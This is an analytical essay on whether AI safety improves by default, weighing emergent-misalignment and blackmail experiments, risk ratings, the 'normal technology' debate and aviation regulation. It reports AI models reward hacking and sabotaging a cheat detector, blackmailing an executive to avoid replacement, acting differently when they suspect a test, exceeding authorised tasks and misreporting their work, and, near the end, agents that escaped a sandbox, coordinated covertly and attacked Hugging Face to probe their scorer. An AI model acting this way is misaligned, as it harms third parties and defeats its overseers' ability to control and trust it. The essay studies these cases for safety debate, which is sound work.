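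Later work found the effect easy to produce and to reverse. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in models with half a billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced the effect to identifiable patterns of activity inside the network. They associated one especially important pattern with a "toxic persona". Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

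That is the kind of control Belrose and Pope had in mind, but the repair worked on a fault that the researchers had created and knew how to measure. At Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a more natural cause in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward. In one test, it tried about 12 per cent of the time to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating.

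Standard safety training made this model behave well in conversations but left problems when it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked much better. It still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, apparently because it no longer associated cheating with being bad. This remedy is easy for developers to use, but they had to discover it first, and few people would have guessed it from the general claim that training rewards what people want.

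### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic also tested models that nobody had retrained to behave badly. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models from several companies in simulated businesses. Each model had an ordinary business goal and could read and send e-mails. In the best-known scenario, the model came across both an executive's plan to replace it and damaging personal information about him.

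Many models resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In versions without a threat of replacement, a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, the models did not resort to blackmail. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced but did not eliminate it.

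Critics called the scenarios contrived, with some justification. The researchers had closed off most harmless ways for a model to achieve its goal and had put the useful secret almost directly in front of it. A model trained on fiction might guess what was supposed to happen next, as a human reader would. The team acknowledged both problems and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. A rate of 96 per cent in a scene built to provoke blackmail is therefore very weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real office.

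Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticised research of this kind more generally in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for proper control conditions, clearer theories and less talk of what models want.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it thought it was a test. This makes the blackmail harder to dismiss as play-acting, because one would expect the opposite if the model had merely been playing along with an obvious story. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random, and something else about those runs may have influenced both what the model wrote and what it did. The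 result still suggests that good behaviour in a test may partly reflect the model's recognition that it is being tested, which is a problem for anyone who relies on tests.

The experiment refutes the claim that standard training reliably prevents serious misbehaviour in every situation. To learn how often situations like those in the experiment occur, a company needs to monitor its models in ordinary use.

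### What "low" risk means

Anthropic's published assessments give some of that evidence. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), which reports its tests of the model, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic also reported in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model had the best scores so far on its automated behavioural audit, which covers about 2,000 scenarios according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Anthropic found the new model much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given.

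"Low" is a worse rating than it sounds, because Anthropic's earlier assessments had said "very low". The *2025 pilot risk report* judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 very low but not completely negligible, and the system card for Claude Opus 5 still said "very low" in July 2026. The rating changed to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic said it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests, four of which it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It therefore rated Opus 5.5 less safe than earlier models with worse test scores, and good scores are less reassuring when there is reason to doubt how much the tests can detect.

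The July card also reports on Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 in use inside the company. The model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, always to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no malicious actions and no attempts to evade oversight. This is a very good record for a programming tool, but a rate just below 0.01 per cent would still mean almost 100 attempts in every million outputs, and people use such models on a huge scale.

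Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) justifies the rating by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards, including monitoring, sandboxes and protection of the models' parameters, would probably stop much of the remaining harm. The rating therefore describes the risk with containment in place and does not show that containment is unnecessary.

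Anthropic bases its claim about hidden misalignment on experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour. It judges that each kind of evidence makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". That reasoning is sound if the kinds of evidence fail for different reasons. But if models can tell when people are testing them, tests of earlier and new models could mislead in the same way. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

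Outside critics have made similar points. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that an earlier card was more reassuring than its evidence justified. It questions whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure, and objects that the AI models judging the results were too similar to the model being judged. It does not claim that the model was unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks that alignment methods are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is rising even though no disaster has happened yet. The lack of a disaster is still some evidence for the optimists' view, but it comes from models weaker than future ones.

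### The model that OpenAI did not release

Less than a week after Opus 5.5 came out, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking for further instructions.

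Digital Trends, in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, reports that the model was otherwise better than its predecessor. It was more capable at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles and also stay within its permissions. Her claim is plausible, because a reward for finishing the task favours getting past an obstacle whether the user wants the agent to get around it or it is there to keep the agent out.

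This is strong evidence against the view that safety takes no effort. OpenAI has ample money and expertise and good reason to want an obedient product, yet its newer, more capable model was worse at staying within limits. Supporters of default safety can fairly reply that the tests worked and users never received the model. Engadget reports in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that the company will investigate the cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use rewards to teach it the correct behaviour. If that succeeds, the fault will have been the kind of development setback familiar from other industries.

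The two views can be combined in a simple formula:

P(faulty model reaches users) = P(training produces a fault) × P(tests miss it)

Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault after training, and tests catch nine faults in ten. Then one model in 100 reaches users with a serious fault. If better training reduces the faulty models to one in 20, but tests miss two faults in ten because the models are more capable, one model in 100 still reaches users with a serious fault. A developer can therefore improve its training every year without making its released models any safer.

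The formula also leaves out the time before release, when staff may already be using a model and researchers are testing it for faults. Until the tests are complete, nobody knows whether the model is one of the faulty ones, which is a reason to restrict what a new model can access even if most turn out well.

### Whether safety will take care of itself

Some proponents accept that today's models have faults but expect companies to fix these faults as they come to rely on AI for important work. The shelving of Astra fits this expectation well, because an agent that misreports its work is a poor product.

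Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who writes on the blog Windows on Theory, uses aviation to explain why AI safety may still improve too slowly. About one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but reaching that rate took decades. Deaths per passenger-kilometre fell roughly a hundredfold over 50 years, halving about every seven and a half years. At that pace, they would fall by about 60 per cent in a decade. Barak thinks that in the same time AI could go from something like a bicycle to something like a spaceship. Success is also harder to define for AI than for an airline, which can count safe landings, because a general-purpose system can go wrong in as many ways as there are uses for intelligence.

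The comparison may understate how quickly AI can be repaired. An airline has to modify its aircraft one at a time, while a developer can correct a model once and send the new version to every user. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a few hundred examples were enough for a repair. But Barak also gives a software example of people acting slowly on a known problem. In 1996, researchers found weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using MD5 in 2020.

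AI might do the safety work, which would let safety keep pace with everything else. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research themselves, had mitigated all ten failures they were given as targets. This is encouraging because it suggests that fixing known faults could take much less human labour. However, a mitigated fault may still occur less often or in a milder form, and someone has to identify a failure before it can become a target. Carlsmith and Anthropic worry most about faults that no test has revealed.

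Barak had argued earlier that an "AI scientist" would not solve the problem in time. He expects no pause between the arrival of AI that can do expert safety research and the widespread use of powerful agents, because companies release each improvement as it comes. He also does not expect one brilliant idea to be enough. He thinks safety, like computer security, will need many imperfect layers of protection, including training, testing and monitoring, and that developers must build much of this before the automated researchers are ready. He would always reserve a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power for safety, so that companies could not keep putting the work off until their AI could do it for them.

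## The argument that AI is an ordinary technology

Barak's comparison with computer security reassures some people because societies have dealt with dangerous technologies before. Electricity, cars and aeroplanes all killed people, and engineers, regulators and courts made them much safer. If AI is the same kind of technology, the same methods should work. Sotala and Yampolskiy record an early version of this view from Bryson, who thought AGI would bring ethical and social dangers, but no worse than those of other technologies.

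This argument depends on whether AI resembles earlier technologies in the ways that made them manageable, not on an AI system's goals. With those technologies, people usually discovered faults before they caused irreparable damage, someone was accountable for the harm, and people had time to learn.

### Ng's laptop

In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, Andrew Ng argues that AI is not inherently unsafe by comparing it with a laptop. People can use a laptop well or badly, so Ng sees no sense in calling the laptop safe or unsafe. He thinks the same is true of AI, because it is a general-purpose technology with many applications. He prefers to talk about "responsible AI", so that people concentrate on what someone builds with the technology. He also wants to stamp out harmful applications, such as sexual deepfakes, misinformation, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive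 products.

Ng accepts that some machines can be unsafe because of how they are built. An aeroplane, for example, is unsafe if it is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot. He puts cars, blenders, dialysis machines and power plants in the same group. So the question is whether AI is more like a laptop or an aeroplane. Being general-purpose does not settle it, because electricity is general-purpose too, and a badly insulated cable can kill a careful user. Even laptops can be built with dangerous faults. In 2006 Dell recalled about four million laptop batteries because they could overheat and catch fire.

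A trained model can have such faults before anyone builds an application with it. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, tended to go beyond the tasks its users had authorised, and even a careful user who gave sensible instructions could have run into this. Ng could reply that the danger came from letting the model act, which is a choice about its application. That reply is fair for a model that only answers questions but weaker for an agent, because people buy agents to act without constant supervision, and how well an agent keeps to its limits depends largely on how its developer trained it.

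### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a much more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. The word does not mean trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They present this as the middle of the range of futures they consider possible, and their analysis excludes military AI.

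Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" blurs the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change its surroundings. People who fear a loss of control expect AI to become more powerful as a result of becoming more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Researchers who worry about superintelligence are usually pessimistic about limiting a system's power, so they try to give it good aims instead. Of the four conditions for serious harm, Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on access to the world and the strength of the defences.

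Narayanan and Kapoor draw their methods of control from other kinds of engineering. Auditors can assess a system before and during its use. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. A circuit breaker can stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. Designers can make its actions reversible. The principle of least privilege, taken from computer security, gives each program or employee only the access that a task requires. They don't want a human to approve every action, because the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them or the company would lose to a less careful rival.

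Narayanan and Kapoor recommend least privilege, which is a form of containment, so anyone who cites them to show that agents need no confinement has misread them. They do oppose attempts to keep capable models from the public, but that is a separate question from whether to confine agents.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that control without alignment is possible and doesn't "even seem particularly hard". Their confidence depends on the claim that AI will not be much more capable than people using AI. They point out that modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors and owe their power to knowledge and tools. They argue that AI is another tool, so the right comparison is between AI alone and people working with AI.

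"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that chess is an exception, because a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves, but it expects few important tasks to be like that. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. It gives little weight to experiments in which an AI persuades someone to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity without being persuaded.

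Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, objected that there is no reason evolution on the savanna would have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never claimed human ability was fixed. Better polls, training and software make forecasters better, and AI can help provide all three. This reply deals with Alexander's point about biology, but it depends on people still contributing something when they work with AI. If they do best by accepting whatever the AI suggests, as in chess, then comparing their performance with that of AI alone no longer shows that they are in control.

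### Trust earned in small steps

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a system with a badly mistaken aim would be trusted with important decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, the owner would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well, so a machine literal-minded enough to turn the world into paperclips would have failed many earlier tests.

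This is a good answer to the simplest version of the paperclip story, because the robot's fault shows while little is at stake. It is less convincing for a model that behaves better when it thinks people are testing it, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail experiments. How such a model behaves in the early, easy stages is a weaker guide to how it will behave later. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. They note that developers can examine the inside of a system, that advances in AI also help to detect deception, and that outside defences remain if the model itself goes wrong. These advantages help only if developers use them before giving the model more access.

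Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The example also supports caution, because astronomers had reason to keep watching the asteroid even though the true chance might have been zero. AI developers have to decide how much access to give their systems before the research is complete.

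### Why the effects may come slowly

The essay's best-known claim is that AI will transform the economy over decades rather than years. After a method such as the large language model is invented, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws may have to change. In a presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan traces these stages for programming, from language models to an AI code editor, then to individuals creating simple apps for themselves, and finally to extreme personalisation.

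Electricity followed this pattern. Its benefits did not show clearly in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required different training and working practices.

Safety concerns slow progress further. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it partly relied on doctors having suspected the condition. Safety also slowed the development of self-driving cars. The game-playing program AlphaZero could improve by playing against itself for a few hours, but cars had to learn on real roads, where mistakes injure people, and took over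 two decades to develop.

A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows why such steps matter. Let b be the share of a project's time that AI cannot shorten, and suppose AI does everything else s times faster. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, five of them for trials in patients. If AI does everything except the trials 100 times faster, the drug still takes just over five years, so the project is only about twice as fast. But if the trials made up only 1 per cent of the original time, the project would be about 50 times faster. Sotala and Yampolskiy use similar reasoning to warn that AI development might seem to accelerate only mildly while much of it depends on people, then accelerate very sharply once little of it does.

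Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI that improves itself to become superintelligent, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems are mostly outside the systems. An AI cannot shorten a clinical trial or persuade a regulator by rewriting its own code. They say in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a better successor. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

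### What slow adoption does not protect against

*AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the claim that AI's effects will be gradual to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The second claim does not follow from the first, because something quite new can also arrive slowly at first. The paper says many of their policies may be right, but for the opposite reason. If AI is not normal, defenders have even more need to keep up with attackers.

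In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), Derek Thompson accepts that AI has so far affected the economy much as an ordinary technology would, but he is far more worried about attacks on computer systems and the misuse of biology. He thinks AI's dangers are abnormal because some of its abilities surprise even its developers. Narayanan and Kapoor replied later that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that they had never relied on slow adoption to protect people from attackers. A hospital may need years to change its procedures, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. Their defense against misuse is to make society harder to harm, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

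The reply makes Narayanan and Kapoor's position clearer and narrower. If slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, then the evidence from electricity and factories, the most convincing part of their case, shows how quickly AI will change ordinary work but not how safe it is. They say themselves that a person can accept their economic argument and reject the one about safety.

Accidents can also happen before adoption begins. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recounts how the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had broken out of a sandbox at OpenAI. That did not require any customer to adopt anything, so the speed of adoption is a poor guide to risks inside the companies that build AI.

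### Whether there is a limit to machine intelligence

LeCun also expects AI to advance gradually. Speaking in Seoul on 12 October 2026 as chairman of his company AMI Labs, he called an AI takeover science fiction. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued that AI develops step by step in several fields, so a machine with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He said that today's AI is not clever enough to control people and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what humans already know. The exception for software is a problem for his argument because banks, hospitals and power grids run on software.

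Others have argued that superintelligence will never exist, and Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise several of their arguments. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that there are no good examples of algorithms that people could keep improving indefinitely. Sorting illustrates his point. Sorting 1,000 items by comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons. A well-known better method never needs more than about 9,000, and mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing pairs can guarantee success with fewer than 8,530. Improvement therefore has a limit, and a good programmer soon gets close to it. But the better method is more than 50 times as efficient as the obvious one. Nobody knows how far human thinking is from its limit, and a machine could far surpass people without improving indefinitely.

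The physicist David Deutsch argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so there is no higher kind of reasoning for a machine to reach. In his view, computers can at best speed up the experiments that scientists need to test their theories. Even if he is right about kinds of reasoning, speed could matter a lot. A machine that reasoned exactly as a person does, but 1,000 times faster, would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Experiments would often slow it down, as Deutsch says, but many tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, don't require a laboratory.

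Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, thinks a single computer is very unlikely to become superintelligent because groups always outmatch individuals. He expects superintelligence to come from a "global brain" that connects everyone on Earth. Groups can indeed do things no individual can, such as design and build an airliner. But AI systems can form groups too. J. Storrs Hall, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite, agrees that one machine would gain more from trade than from improving itself alone, but suggests that a community of machines trading with one another could outpace humans.

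A more modest claim is that today's methods will not lead to general intelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reports a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI will have to return to systems that reason with symbols, and LeCun wants systems that learn from the world and not only from text. These views about method give some reason to expect delay, but LeCun is trying to build the replacement himself, and the weaknesses of language models will not make their successors safe.

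Part of the Brookings article has dated quickly. In July 2025 it found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. Thirteen months later, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had done AI research, reducing all ten of the model faults they were given, though this work falls well short of superintelligence.

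Serious harm does not require great intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Slammer, a simple self-copying program that could not reason but infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Showing that AI will never far surpass humans would therefore rule out only some of the ways AI could be dangerous.

### What the measurements measure

People on both sides cite figures about AI's progress, and the figures often seem to conflict because they measure different things.

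| Measure | What it tracks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Success on set problems with checkable answers | Work that calls for judgement |
| Time horizon | How long a task a model can usually manage | Rare but costly failures |
| Study of professionals using AI | How much AI helps them with realistic work | Slower changes to whole organisations |
| Survey of users or firms | How many of them use AI | How much they use it, and for what |
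| Share of working hours | How heavily people use AI at work | The value or danger of each use |
| Economic growth and employment | Changes in the whole economy | What caused them, and risks that have not yet done harm |

Benchmark scores are most informative for tasks with clear answers. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals very little about its ability to practise law. The exam mainly tests knowledge of the subject, which suits a language model. But preparing a legal filing takes strategy, and good lawyers can disagree about the result.

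METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tries to get closer to real work by measuring time horizons. Its researchers record how long skilled people take over a range of tasks and estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, so it cannot be relied on for tasks of that length. The two hours refer to the person's working time and do not limit how long the model can work.

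Every test of this kind has a ceiling. If the longest tasks in a set take a person two days, and a model completes nearly all of them, researchers learn that its horizon is long but not how long. Benchmarks have the same problem when models score close to full marks, which researchers call saturation. A flat line at the top of such a chart is therefore evidence neither that AI has reached a limit nor that it is superintelligent, since the test contained nothing harder. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to climbing a mountain and finding that the apparent summit was a false one.

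An AI agent's reliability needs its own measurement. Suppose an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 95 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. The agent will complete about 60 per cent of such tasks (0.95 to the power of 10). At 99 per cent per step, it will complete about 90 per cent. A small gain in accuracy on single steps can therefore make an agent much more useful, but an agent with impressive accuracy on single steps may still be unfit for unsupervised work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with others, proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

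Kapoor and Narayanan's view of what agents can do changed a little in 2026. In May, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Writing in their newsletter with three colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had not published the code or logs or checked whether the agents had copied existing work. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They wanted independent researchers to test such claims, because tasks this long are too expensive for ordinary benchmarks.

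Figures on use suggest slower change. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Researchers estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor add that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI released the first of them. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024. These figures are old by the standards of AI, but Thompson found little sign of upheaval in May 2026 either, when economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5 per cent.

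AI's capabilities can improve rapidly while the economy changes slowly. A programmer may write code twice as fast while her company releases no more software than before, because someone still has to decide what customers want, check the code and fix what breaks. Similarly, a survey of whether firms use AI counts a company that summarises a few e-mails in the same way as one that has rebuilt its business around agents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to continue without a sudden change in the economy, so they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

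Neither kind of figure measures danger directly. Long time horizons show what an agent might be able to do, but not whether it would try. Low use at work shows that people have not come to depend on AI, which limits the damage a widespread failure could do. But it is little reassurance about a single capable agent that gets into the wrong network, because such an agent would barely affect the statistics on working hours.

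### What makes flying safe

LeCun also claimed in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets if developers follow proper safety standards. He did not show that such standards exist for AI, and aviation's standards are very demanding.

Lawfare notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration has to approve a new aeroplane before airlines can use it, and that other rules cover who may fly it, how airlines maintain it, how passengers behave and where it may land. The maker of a large airliner has to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight. They can estimate this because they know how often parts fail. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Nobody has comparable failure rates for language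 models, and using a second copy of a model to check the first gives much less protection than a second sensor does, because the two copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Some AI products need approval. American regulators supervise AI in medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for uses it considers high-risk. General-purpose models face much less regulation. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan described a licensing requirement for American AI companies as only a rumour.

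When an aeroplane crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates and publishes its findings. The airline and the manufacturer therefore don't control what the public learns, and others can avoid the same fault. The EU has made a start on this for AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that developers must report serious incidents to European regulators, who may share the information with American ones. It also warns that the duty has important limits, and that cases like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported if regulators read it narrowly. After that attack, OpenAI conducted its own investigation and announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. This is useful,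 but it does not replace the kind of independent investigation that follows a plane crash.

Liability gives companies a further reason to be careful. Under an international treaty, airlines must compensate the families of passengers who die in an accident, up to a set amount, even if the airline was not at fault. People harmed by AI can also sue under ordinary law, and in 2024 the EU adopted a directive that treats software as a product for liability purposes. But they may find it harder than the passengers' families to prove what caused their loss. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same difference between transport and social media. When a car or an aeroplane fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done, and neither markets nor regulators have done much to restrain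 them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others to be like social media.

They are more hopeful about self-driving cars, where the careful companies have tended to win. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Cruise lost its licence because a regulator had the power to take it away. The example shows that companies can benefit from being careful when the law punishes carelessness, not that they would be equally careful without the law.

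Even aviation's safety system can fail. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, although its software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing had rushed the aircraft to compete with a rival, and the FAA had trusted Boeing too much. People often worry that AI companies and their regulators will make the same mistakes. The death toll was terrible but limited, because aeroplanes can't copy themselves and regulators could find every one. Nobody can withdraw an AI model in the same way once its parameters are on thousands of private computers.

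The comparison with aviation is therefore a reason to build strong safeguards rather than do without them. An ordinary accident can also be unacceptable. The term "normal accident" in the Foundation for American Innovation's title comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for disasters that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce however careful their operators are. He thought some such technologies were too dangerous to keep.

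Aviation also has a form of containment. American rules confine flight tests to areas over open water or thinly populated land with little air traffic, and test pilots carry no paying passengers. Engineers can accept these limits simply because they have not yet seen a new aeroplane fly, without thinking that it is hostile.

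## What the unauthorized actions of AI agents in 2026 show

Cybersecurity tests of AI agents need to run in an isolated area, because the agents practise breaking into computers. In July 2026, agents in such a test at OpenAI got out of the test area and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. LeCun thinks the incident shows only that OpenAI built a bad test area, while others think it shows that capable agents will overstep their instructions to get a result. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have both published long accounts of the incident, so readers can check each interpretation against the facts.

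### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack flawed software. In each task, an agent has to use one particular flaw to get into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI says it ran the tasks in sandboxes but switched off some of its usual safeguards, including filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, to measure the models' full abilities.

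The agents reached the internet on 8 July and took over parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of the units that process the company's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They moved from the first unit to several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also used other people's accounts and computing resources, and attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

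METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives figures for how many agents took part. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and records of their work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

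About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Copies of one model tend to behave alike in similar situations, and these copies were also reading one another's messages, so the actions of 700 agents are less damning than the independent decisions of 700 people would be. The number still matters to anyone who builds defences, because a tendency in one model can appear in hundreds of agents at once.

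### What the agents were trying to achieve

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw that an agent was supposed to use sometimes gave no way of reaching the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way to pass.

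The agents soon worked out the correct flags without completing the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to inspect the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

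As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had got its flag, so the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the flags they already had. The attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary even as a way of cheating. The agents carried out this large break-in because they wrongly expected the test to check how they had got their flags.

METR could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and used AI software to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Many agents gave more than one reason. Ninety-seven wrote about getting information on the scorer or access to it, 89 about finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 about gaining shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 about helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting carefully, and a model's written reasoning may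 leave out some of what influences its behaviour.

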